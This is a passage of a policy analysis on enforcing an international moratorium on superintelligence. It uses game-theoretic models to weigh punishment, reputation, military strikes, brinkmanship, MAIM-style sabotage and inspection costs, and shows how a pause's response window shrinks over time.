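The discussion so far has assumed only two states. When there are more, each can hope that others will punish a violator. Suppose five countries could uphold a moratorium by cutting off trade with a violator, at a total cost of 5. If the moratorium is worth 2 to each of them, the total benefit is 10, so they should go ahead. But a country that quietly keeps trading saves its share of the cost and may pick up business that the others have given up. If every country reasons this way, none of them will cut off trade.

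Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) models how many countries can uphold an agreement without outside enforcement. A country that cooperates pays a cost *c* and receives *d* for every cooperating country, including itself. A country that defects pays nothing and receives *b* for every cooperating country. The countries punish cheating with a strategy called Getting-Even, which requires the violator to cooperate alone for as many rounds as it cheated.

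During the punishment, each of the other countries gets *b*, because only the violator is cooperating. If they forgave the violator, all *N* countries would cooperate and each would get *dN* − *c*. They carry out the punishment only if *b* is at least as large as that, so the agreement can have at most

N ≤ (b + c) / d

members. Suppose *b* and *d* are 3 and *c* is 4. With two countries, the injured one gets 3 by punishing and 2 by forgiving, so it punishes. With three, each injured country still gets 3 by punishing but would get 5 by forgiving. Two countries can sustain this agreement and three cannot.

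If *b* and *d* are 1 and *c* is 149, the limit is 150 countries, but a full agreement gives each of them only 1. In the first example, 150 cooperating countries would get 446 each, but an agreement among more than two would not hold. Barrett concludes that countries can sustain broad cooperation only when they gain little from it. In the FAO model, the largest possible agreement also grows, from 67 countries to 102, as the total gain falls by more than half.

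In Barrett's model, two countries in a prisoner's dilemma can always sustain cooperation if they are patient enough, which is encouraging for a moratorium between the United States and China. The model is less encouraging for a treaty that depends on many governments to punish violations. But it assumes that all countries are alike, whereas only a few control the supply of advanced AI chips. That small group could impose a serious penalty without waiting for the rest.

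Barrett also argues that a treaty which can deter countries from staying outside needs no separate penalty for cheating, because the most harm a member can do is to behave as if it had never signed. This argument assumes that countries can see what the others do. A state that openly leaves an AI moratorium prompts its rival to restart and gets R, while a state that stays in and cheats secretly has a chance of getting T. Secret cheating can therefore be more tempting than leaving, so a treaty needs penalties for it even if no state wants to stay out.

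A right to withdraw complicates punishment. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms let either side leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers START perhaps the closest precedent for limits on AI. Such a clause gives a dissatisfied state an alternative to cheating and gives its rival time to prepare. But a violator could announce its withdrawal on the day it was caught. If leaving cancelled the penalties, every punitive response would become a restorative one. To prevent this, the treaty would have to say that penalties for earlier breaches survive withdrawal.

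### When the violator is a great power

By the time Roberts reassessed Iklé's argument in 2001, governments had far more ways to respond to violations. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures. Many treaties had their own bodies for resolving disputes, and the Security Council had become the last resort for breaches of the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Yet Roberts found few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance without regime change.

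Punishment was weak partly because most parties to a treaty did not feel threatened by a particular breach. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. The great powers also had interests of their own. The Security Council was united against Iraq at first but later split, partly because some permanent members wanted to resume the oil trade.

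Roberts saw one advantage over Iklé's time, because the worst violators in 2001 were isolated states such as Iraq and North Korea, and the great powers could in principle act together against them. An AI moratorium would not have that advantage, since the states most able to break out are the United States and China. Either could veto Security Council action, and sanctions against either would badly damage the countries that imposed them. Smaller members might also depend on the violator for trade or military protection.

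Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that nuclear arms control is a good model for the rules of an AI agreement but not for its enforcement. His main evidence is the American restrictions on chip exports to China. Within a year of the US tightening them, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, which the restrictions were meant to prevent. This shows that a great power can work around an embargo, but the embargo may still have slowed China down.

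A more basic problem with a chip embargo as punishment for a breakout is that it works slowly. It denies the violator new chips in later years but doesn't remove the ones already hidden. If those chips are enough to gain a decisive lead within months, the embargo comes too late. It works better against a breakout that would take several years.

Amir prefers rules that each country wants to follow whatever its rivals do, such as keeping humans in control of lethal force and setting up crisis hotlines. Such rules need little punishment to hold. But they would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, so they are a substitute for a moratorium rather than a way to uphold one.

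### Doubtful evidence and small breaches

A violator can also avoid punishment by disputing the facts. Iklé thought evidence of a breach had to strike the public as "authoritative and impartial". Roberts writes that many American allies had come to distrust American evidence, partly because the Reagan administration failed to substantiate its claims that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. Roberts also notes that other governments find it easier to argue about evidence than to impose penalties. An AI violation would give them plenty to argue about, since a satellite picture of a data center's industrial chillers does not show what its chips are doing.

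If a state accuses its rival of cheating and is right, restarting raises the state's payoff from 0.6 to 1.0, a gain of 0.4. If the accusation is false, restarting destroys a working agreement and lowers the state's payoff by 1.5. Restarting is therefore worthwhile only if the accusation is at least 79% likely to be true (1.5 / 1.9).

Few accusations would meet that standard. In the earlier example of false alarms, only about 30% of the inspectors' accusations were true. If a second, independent inspection also found a breach, the figure would still rise only to 77%. For a single accusation to justify a restart, inspectors would have to cut their false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1%. It would be sensible for a state to wait for better evidence, but its rival would then have less reason to fear punishment.

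Waiting also weakens the punishment itself. If the violator collects T for *n* years before the others respond, the condition for the grim strategy becomes

δⁿ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

A response after three years would deter a short-sighted government with a discount factor of 0.7, but a response after four would not. With a fast-moving technology, the violator might not need that long.

A careful violator may never commit a breach worth punishing. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) warned that incremental violations of the nuclear arms agreements could shift the military balance. Under an AI moratorium, a state might train a model slightly above the limit, fail to declare a few hundred chips, or keep inspectors waiting for a week. Suppose each step harms the other side by 0.1 a year. Ending the moratorium would harm it by 1.5 a year, so it would tolerate 15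 steps before it preferred a race. By then the violator might be close to a breakout.

A treaty could partly solve this problem by setting a modest penalty for each minor breach, so that the injured state would not have to choose between ending the moratorium and doing nothing. If inspectors caught half of all minor breaches and reversed the gains from those they caught, a fine larger than the gain would make the average breach unprofitable. The parties would have to agree on these penalties in advance, because a state that has just broken a rule will argue that the breach was too small to matter.

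### Automatic penalties

If governments hesitate to punish, the treaty could make penalties begin automatically as soon as inspectors reported a breach and continue unless the parties voted to stop them. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar mechanism for United Nations sanctions. Penalties could also be applied through hardware, with the issuer of the chip licences that Aarne and Petrie propose refusing to renew those of a state that inspectors had found in breach.

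Automatic penalties would bring *q*, the chance of a response, close to 100%. It would then be enough for inspectors to find half of all breakouts, whereas they would have to find 64% if the chance of a response were 50%. Automatic penalties would also prevent countries from avoiding their share of the burden by waiting for others to act.

But automatic penalties would also punish innocent states after a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 10% and the penalty leaves a state with 0, complying is worth 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25. The required detection rate is (3.2 − 2.25) / 3.2, or about 30%. This is still lower than the 39% needed with a restorative response, so the harsh penalty deters better even with some mistakes. However, states would gain less from joining, and a government that distrusted the inspectors might refuse to join.

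A treaty's members can also change it. If the United States and China both gained by suspending an automatic penalty, they could agree to suspend it. Automatic rules therefore work better against hesitation and free-riding than against the temptation to forgive. They would help more if the injured state profited from the penalty, since it would then have no reason to vote for suspension.

### Reputation

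A government that breaks a moratorium may also lose other governments' trust in its promises on trade, borders or nuclear weapons. If this loss of trust lowers its payoff by 1.0, a violator that is caught gets 0 instead of 1.0 from a return to the race, and the required detection rate falls from 32% to 22%. A punitive response would have the same effect, but someone would have to organise it.

Concern for reputation can also make enforcers more willing to punish. If a state forgives one breach, its other partners learn that they can cheat safely, so it may punish even when punishing does it more harm than the breach did. This is probably the best answer to the worry about renegotiation, since other governments would be watching how the two settle their dispute. The United States, for example, has many alliances that depend on its willingness to carry out threats even when doing so harms it.

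It is uncertain how much concern for its reputation would deter a state from breaking a moratorium. Iklé thought other countries would forget a violation too soon for their disapproval to matter much, and governments often go on dealing with a great power that has broken its word because they need its market or its protection. A state that expected superintelligence to make it dominant would also care little about whether others would sign treaties with it afterwards.

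### Managing breaches instead of punishing them

The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, whom Barrett quotes, think this attention to punishment is misplaced. They argue that states keep most treaties because they accept a norm of compliance. They observe that treaties rarely authorise sanctions, governments rarely use the ones they have, and sanctions seldom work. They attribute most breaches to unclear rules or a lack of capacity, and their remedy is to clarify the rules, help the state comply and keep talking.

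The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that governments comply so often because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. Where cheating would be very tempting, governments avoid ambitious agreements because they cannot or will not enforce them. If so, a good record of compliance with undemanding treaties is weak evidence that states would comply with a moratorium, which would require them to give up one of the most valuable technologies in the world.

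Barrett tests the disagreement by assuming that the Chayeses are right and every country keeps its promises. Countries can still decide whether to sign. With five countries and the payoffs from the earlier example (*b* and *d* at 3, *c* at 4), only two sign, and the other three benefit without contributing. Even with a norm of compliance, then, a treaty still needs penalties to deter countries from staying outside it.

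The management approach is more useful inside a moratorium, for the many breaches that no government intended. A company might exceed the training limit without its government's approval, or two states might honestly disagree about which research the treaty forbids. Treating every such case as the start of a breakout could wreck a sound agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a joint commission for such disputes in the 1970s, but the American defence secretary Caspar Weinberger later called it "a diplomatic carpet" under which Soviet violations had been swept. A similar body for AI would need a deadline after which unresolved disputes went to the governments themselves, so that a state planning a breakout could not use the talks to gain time.

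## Enforcement by force

A state that catches a rival breaking out of a moratorium can attack the rival's project instead of racing it or giving way. This is the harshest punishment anyone has proposed. One advantage over restarting AI development is that a government that thinks superintelligence is deadly would hesitate to build it as a punishment, but might be willing to destroy a rival's project.

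### What a treaty could allow

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in TIME for a moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not signed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of a later plan for sabotage, quotes the line.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* puts the idea into legal form. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and has the same limit on training as the draft by Scher and colleagues. Article XII lets a member use force when it has credible evidence that any state, member or not, is building superintelligence or about to start. Except in an emergency, the member must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The force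 must be necessary and proportionate, and the member may not use it to take territory or change a government. The member must announce what would make it stop, and must stop once the threat is gone.

These limits on force restrain members less than they appear to. A member can attack without anyone's approval, because the treaty's 15-seat council reviews the action only afterwards. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council all have seats on this council, but it decides by majority and none of them has a veto. The treaty also presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A training run slightly over the limit could therefore justify force, subject to the test of proportionality.

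A violator cannot escape punishment by withdrawing from the treaty. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other members may still attack it later if it tries to build superintelligence.

Members also promise not to retaliate against a lawful strike, but a government that had already broken the treaty's main rule would have little reason to keep this promise. The legal basis for such strikes is also doubtful. The treaty relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but most lawyers consider a preventive attack illegal without Security Council approval, and a country that never signed the treaty has not agreed to any exception to that rule.

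### When an attack pays

A state starts a preventive war to keep a rival from becoming stronger. The war is worthwhile only if the expected shift in power exceeds the cost of fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, and the first would have a 50% chance of winning a war today but only a 20% chance once its rival finishes a new weapon. If war costs 0.1, attacking now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Waiting is worth about 0.2, because the weakened state would have to accept a settlement that reflects its lower chance of winning. The shift of 0.3 is larger than the cost, so the state attacks. If war cost 0.4, attacking would be worth only 0.1, so the state would wait.

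*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) applies this reasoning to states deciding whether to arm. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of attack deters it and peace prevails. If a state can hide its investment, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

In this example, a state might need little evidence to attack. If it is unsure whether its rival is arming, the expected shift is 0.3 multiplied by the probability that the rival is. If the state would lose 0.1 by fighting, an attack is worthwhile once that probability exceeds one-third, so it might attack a rival that was probably innocent. If it would lose only 0.03, the threshold would fall to 10%. A state that was keeping a moratorium enforced by force would therefore have a strong reason to let inspectors prove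 it.

Suppose that, after an AI breakout, a strike has a 60% chance of restoring the moratorium, which is worth 2.5 to the injured state, and that a failed strike leaves that state with 0. The strike is worth 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 before its costs. Restarting the race is worth 1.0, so the strike is the better choice only if it costs less than 0.5. Even if the strike were certain to succeed, it would have to cost less than 1.5. But if the chance of success were still 60% and the violator were so far ahead that racing was pointless, the injured state's alternative would be to wait, which is worth 0.6, and it would strike at any cost below 0.9. A state may thus become more willing to attack as its other options disappear.

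Attacking a violator is far more dangerous if it has nuclear weapons. Suppose the attacker would lose 0.2 from the strike itself and another 10 if it led to nuclear war. To keep the expected loss below 0.5, the chance of nuclear war must be below 3%. If the attacker would lose 100 in a nuclear war, the chance must be below 0.3%. The same strike might well be worthwhile against a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. Force is therefore easiest to use against the countries least likely to build superintelligence, and hardest against the United States and China.

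Superintelligence might not change this, if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents could survive it. The violator would then gain less power from a breakout, so its rival would have less reason to attack. But Karl Mueller, writing alongside Fearon in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack because it feared a breakthrough that was impossible.

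### Threats that leave something to chance

Hardly any government would deliberately start a nuclear war over a data centre, so a threat to do so is not credible. The economist Thomas Schelling, writing about nuclear strategy during the Cold War, argued that a state can instead take a step, such as a limited strike or a military alert, that might lead to war through accident, panic or misjudgement. The state then only has to be willing to run some risk of war, not to choose it. This is brinkmanship, and Schelling called such a threat one that "leaves something to chance".

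Suppose a nuclear war would leave both states with −10. The violator gets 3.2 if its breakout succeeds and 2.5 if it gives way and returns to the moratorium. It does better to give way if the risk of war from pressing on is more than 0.7 / 13.2, or about 5%. The injured state would get 1.0 from restarting the race. If it expects its threat to work, it should accept a risk of up to 1.5 / 12.5, or 12%, to get back to 2.5. A step with a risk of war between 5% and 12% would therefore give the violator reason to give way and still be worth taking for the injured state.

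That range can disappear if the violator stands to gain more. With T at 10, the violator would press on unless the risk exceeded 37.5%, and the injured state would back down at a much lower risk. But a larger gain for the violator may also mean a worse outcome for the injured state. If the injured state expected −5 from a race instead of 1.0, it would accept a risk of up to 60%, and the violator would again have to back down.

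Brinkmanship also works only by making disaster possible. If each crisis carried a 6% risk of nuclear war, the risk of at least one war over ten crises would be 46%. A moratorium that lasted for decades could not rely on brinkmanship very often.

### How convinced a government would have to be

People who think the threat of force would work usually assume that governments will come to see superintelligence as fatal. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the book's website, argues that leaders who expected themselves and their children to die would sincerely enforce a ban, with military action or even war if necessary. It accepts that a state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but argues that even that state would probably not defy a coalition of great powers that believed their survival was at stake.

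A government's willingness to strike depends heavily on which of these beliefs it holds. Suppose it puts the cost of nuclear war at 10 and of extinction at 30, and looks only at the risk of extinction. The strike again costs 0.2 and has a 60% chance of success. If the government thinks a breakout is 95% likely to kill everyone, it expects the strike to save 0.6 × 0.95 × 30 = 17.1. That is more than the combined cost of the strike and a nuclear war, so it would strike even if war were certain to follow. If it thinks the likelihood is 5%, it expects to save only 0.9 and would accept no more than a 7% risk of nuclear war.

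Sceptics can reply that real governments are much closer to the second case. On this view, a violator with nuclear weapons would only have to make the risk of war look greater than 7% to expect its rival to back down, so the threat of force would not deter it.

The violator also has to judge its rival's beliefs correctly. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone would not break the moratorium, and a government that did not take the danger seriously would not risk a war to enforce it. The threat of force is therefore most useful when the injured state is convinced and the violator is not. But a government that thinks the danger is small may find it hard to believe that its rival is sincerely terrified, and may defy the threat because it assumes the rival is bluffing. The threat would be more believable if the injured state had given up valuable AI projects of its own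 before the crisis.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state might be able to stop a breakout without starting a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would begin with covert interference and attack openly only if that failed. The threat of sabotage would deter each state from trying.

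MAIM does not require a treaty, but it could support one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt only if they could detect and stop violations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may emerge by default, but would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and disrupt it.

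Such a threat would add a deterrent that an ordinary AI race lacks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is at least

[I + (1 − π) × D] / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* is the fixed cost of acting. With *I* at 0.2 and *D* at 10, the prize must be at least 1.3 to justify a strike if π is 90%, and at least 92 if π is 10%. In the paper's model of an AI race, there is no retaliation, and waiting does not make a state safer from catastrophe, so the size of the possible disaster does not discourage racing. A reliable threat of sabotage would give each state a reason to hold back.

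But sabotage may be better at stopping a breakout than at deterring one. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well risk continuing. The payoffs used so far support this objection. If sabotage only returned both states to the moratorium, a violator would get 2.5 if caught, the same as if it had complied, and 3.2 if not. It would lose nothing by trying, however good the inspectors were. If inspectors caught half of all breakouts in time, sabotage would deter only if it also cost the violator at least 0.7 in wasted investment or other damage.

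Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state that nothing could deter. Protecting its project would take money and effort away from research. If the state pressed on despite repeated warnings and minor sabotage, other countries would know its intentions and could justify stronger measures. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to buy time, but a moratorium that depended on sabotage would face frequent attempts to cheat.

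### Where to draw the line

Deterrence also requires a red line, an act that will trigger a response. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest fully automated AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human help. MIRI replies that the problem of small breaches applies here too, because developers approach full automation gradually. By the time the violation was obvious, it might be too late to respond. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, similarly contrast AI development with a missile launch, which nobody could mistake for normal activity.

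Hendrycks and Khoja think there would be time to act, because most projections say automated research would take months to years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. States could clarify their red lines through talks or, if those failed, through minor acts of sabotage.

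A moratorium would make the red line clearer, since inspectors can measure computing power more easily than they can judge how far research has been automated. MIRI recommends setting red lines much earlier, for instance at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. But an early red line is harder to enforce with force. A government might risk war to stop a machine about to become superintelligent, but probably not to stop a training run slightly over the limit.

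### Mistaken and missed attacks

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that the United States and China can watch each other closely enough. In January 2025, senior American officials were surprised by DeepSeek-R1, which owed much to algorithmic advances of a kind that counting chips does not reveal. Research may also be spread over many laboratories and advance faster than spies can report. A state could therefore overlook a real breakout or sabotage a harmless project. If each side feared that the other was about to sabotage it by mistake, both would have a reason to attack first. Spying could also add to the tension, because information about a rival's progress might help a state overtake it.

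Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI finds this proposal circular, because a state needs some way to detect violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspections and talks would reduce the danger. They are right that states may be tempted to attack whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. But if governments prepared for sabotage before they had reliable inspections, a false alarm would be more likely to end in an attack. A moratorium that started with inspections would avoid some of this danger.

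### Whether sabotage would work

Critics also doubt that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could rebuild its data centres, move the work elsewhere or spread it over many sites. MIRI's critique reports that in war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. The author concedes that this is weak evidence about real states, but it is consistent with the critics' doubt. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

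For now, sabotage is more likely to work than these objections suggest. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development depends on enormous data centres that are hard to hide or protect, and on a fragile supply of chips. Securing both would take a long time and slow development. But if states protected their projects from covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable.

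The saboteur might also be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to weigh that before interfering with an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the prospect of losing the project is the deterrent, so MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. Even if that prospect would make a violator fear sabotage, it does not explain why the saboteur would risk a nuclear response.

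Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the whole chain, assuming that the United States is ahead:

- There is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China would take action that delayed American development by at least six months.
- If it did, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war.

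Together these estimates, which are one analyst's guesses, give a chance of about 25% that sabotage, or the threat of it, would restrain the United States. The first two imply a 42% chance that China would act. If sabotage left the United States with 0, a 42% chance would be enough to deter a breakout worth 3.2, for which the threshold is 22%, but not one worth 10, for which the threshold is 75%.

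### Protection or exposure

Mazarr would prefer the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to protect and disperse their own so that an attack would achieve little. He thinks this is safer partly because superintelligence is likely to arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single moment at which one state could seize control. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, as a way to deter conflict without holding back American progress.

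Resilience would make a preventive war less tempting, but it would protect violators as well as compliant states. MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden theirs in ways rivals would find threatening. The treaty on the book's website would go further by requiring members to move their large chip clusters into declared sites open to inspection. That would make violations easier to find and stop, but it would also show every member where to strike if the agreement broke down.

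## How the balance shifts as the pause goes on

The declared sites would also gain computing power during a pause, because members would keep adding chips unless the moratorium stopped chip production too. A state that breaks out in the third year could therefore move much faster than one that breaks out in the first. The worked examples so far leave this out. They use payoffs from Gan and keep both those and the detection probability fixed. Gan also built a model of how the balance changes during a pause. Under its baseline assumptions, the two states are no longer willing to pay for enough inspection after about a year and a half.

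### How a follower catches a leader that has stopped

The model measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can do all the engineering work in machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human experts in every field. A leader at full speed needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1. The follower starts six months behind.

The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means adopting the leader's discoveries, for instance by copying its algorithms or training on its models' outputs. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows.

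Suppose the follower starts 100 points behind a leader that stands still. It gains 3.4 points a month from its own research, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month, or 13.3 points at first. At the initial combined pace the follower would catch up in six months, but it takes 12 because diffusion adds less as the gap shrinks. Once the gap is down to 50 points, diffusion adds less than 7 points a month, and near the end almost all of the follower's gains come from its own research.

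In general, if *a* is the monthly gain from the follower's own research, *b* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *G* the gap, then

catch-up time = (1/b) × ln(1 + bG/a)

The six-month and twelve-month figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both figures are judgments. They are consistent only if China gets about 80% of its progress from the United States, and nobody has measured that share.

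A leader that stopped alone could therefore stay ahead for about a year. In Gan's simulations, pausing alone for that long would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 80% in a full-speed race to 29%. A mutual pause of the same length would reduce it only slightly further, to 27%, but a mutual pause can last longer. The risk falls to 7% with a 24-month mutual pause and to 2.3% with a 36-month one. These figures depend on the assumption that the first state to reach the top of the scale ends the danger from its rival's AI. If both projects stayed dangerous until they finished, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause would be 79%.

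### Why the response window shrinks

In the baseline, computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause. Research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A secret programme launched a year into the pause does its own research twice as fast as one launched on the first day, and one launched after two years does it four times as fast.

In the example, doubling the follower's own research to 6.8 points a month cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8, and a second doubling cuts it to about 5. In the full model, where better AI also speeds up research, the catch-up time is 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 months after two.

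The leader is still as far ahead as when the pause began, but it now has less than half as long to detect and respond to a breakout. Its response window is the catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart its own programme. An inspection system that was fast enough at the start can therefore become too slow. If the follower broke out in month 12 and inspectors discovered it ten months later, the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

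### Where the four payoffs come from

Gan values a state's survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4. If both states comply or both race, each expects half the control, worth 2. If one breaks the pause and the other does not respond, the first gets all 4. Active development reduces a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

| Outcome for a state | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if it does | Cost | Payoff |
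|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply (C) | 90% | 1 + 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Unanswered breakout (T) | 80% | 1 + 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 60% | 1 + 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waits while the rival advances (S) | 80% | 1 + 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value, minus the cost. Mutual compliance, for example, has a payoff of 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, which is 1.5 more than a race. Lower risk accounts for 0.9 of that difference and lower development costs for 0.6.

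### What deterrence needs and what states will pay

Let *m* be the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make while a breakout was under way, and *w* the response window in months. If findings come at random, the chance that none comes in time is e^(−mw), so the detection probability is 1 − e^(−mw). Putting this into the central condition gives the least inspection that deters a breakout:

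**m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w**

With the baseline payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383. The window starts at 12 months, so inspectors need to make 0.383 / 12 = 0.032 findings a month, or about one every 31 months. That rate gives the required 32% chance of detecting a breakout within the window.

The states also have to be willing to pay. If each unit of *m* costs each state an amount *η*, a state will accept the moratorium only if what remains after paying for inspection is at least what it would get from a race:

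**m ≤ (C − R) / η**

Gan sets *η* at 27, so neither state will pay for more than 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 findings a month. The two limits meet at a critical window of 0.383 × 27 / 1.5 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length in month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff from complying after inspection costs | Best detection probability the states would pay for |
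|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | 49% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | 43% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | 38% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | 33% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | 27% |

By month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but paying for enough inspection would leave each state with less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. The states would pay for at most a 27% chance of detection, and deterrence still requires 32%. Even on the first day of the pause, they would not pay for a 50% chance of catching a breakout in time.

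### What moves the date

The table changes one assumption at a time. The pause is due to last 36 months.

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which the moratorium could hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | could not start |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
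| Follower gets 41% of its early progress from diffusion, instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | could not start |
| Leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Both states do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

If inspection costs half as much, the moratorium can in effect last until its planned end, because a breakout begun after month 31.8 could not overtake the leader before the leader is due to restart.

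Each month that the leader spends restarting its programme shortens the response window by a month and ends the moratorium about four months sooner. A government could shorten the restart by keeping its research teams and equipment ready, but its rival might mistake those preparations for a breakout.

A follower that relies on its own research is harder to deter, because its progress does not slow as it nears the leader. If it had the leader's computing power and started six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of inspection would reduce the critical window to 3.45 months, and a moratorium between two such states could then begin. A moratorium may be harder to sustain if the United States and China wait to sign until China depends less on American discoveries.

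When two states are equal in capability, a breakout puts the violator ahead at once, so whether the moratorium holds depends on how large a lead is decisive. If a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress is decisive, the moratorium cannot start. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of such progress, the moratorium can hold until month 12.4. Roussel and colleagues found that a mutual pause was easiest to keep at exact parity, but their model has no inspectors, so it leaves out the time available for a response.

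Unequal stakes matter because the state that gains least from cooperating is the most tempted to cheat. If the leader expects 55% of control in a race, the follower expects only 45%. The follower therefore gains less from the moratorium and is willing to pay less for inspection.

Matched safety research makes mutual compliance safer. In the physical simulation, it cuts the risk remaining after a 36-month pause by 32%. Applying the same cut to the payoffs lowers the risk under compliance from 10% to 6.8% and raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. The critical window then falls to 5.44 months. The moratorium still lasts longer than in the baseline, provided checking the safety work adds less than 27% to the cost of inspection.

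But this assumes that a violator loses the benefit of the shared programme, when in practice it would keep what it had already learned. If the 32% cut applied to breakouts and races as well, T would rise to 3.5 and R to 1.4, the critical window would lengthen to 12.6 months, and the moratorium could not start. Safety research therefore makes a moratorium more durable only if a violator would lose much of the research's benefit.

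### How far to trust the date

Month 18.9 rests on illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of inspection, so it is not a forecast. Modest changes to these values can rule out a moratorium altogether. The critical window would be 17.7 months if T were 5 instead of 3.2, and 21.3 months if forgone benefits reduced C to 2.0. In both cases, the follower would catch up sooner than that even on the first day. The direction of change is more reliable, because the response window shrinks towards zero as long as computing power grows and nothing else changes.

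Even before month 18.9, two governments that distrusted each other might race despite adequate inspections, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout.

The model also leaves out the secrets inspectors might learn and the false alarms they might raise, though it does include the money spent on inspection. If inspectors had a 10% chance of wrongly accusing a complying state and so restarting the race, the critical window would rise to 9.8 months, and the moratorium could hold only until about month 8.

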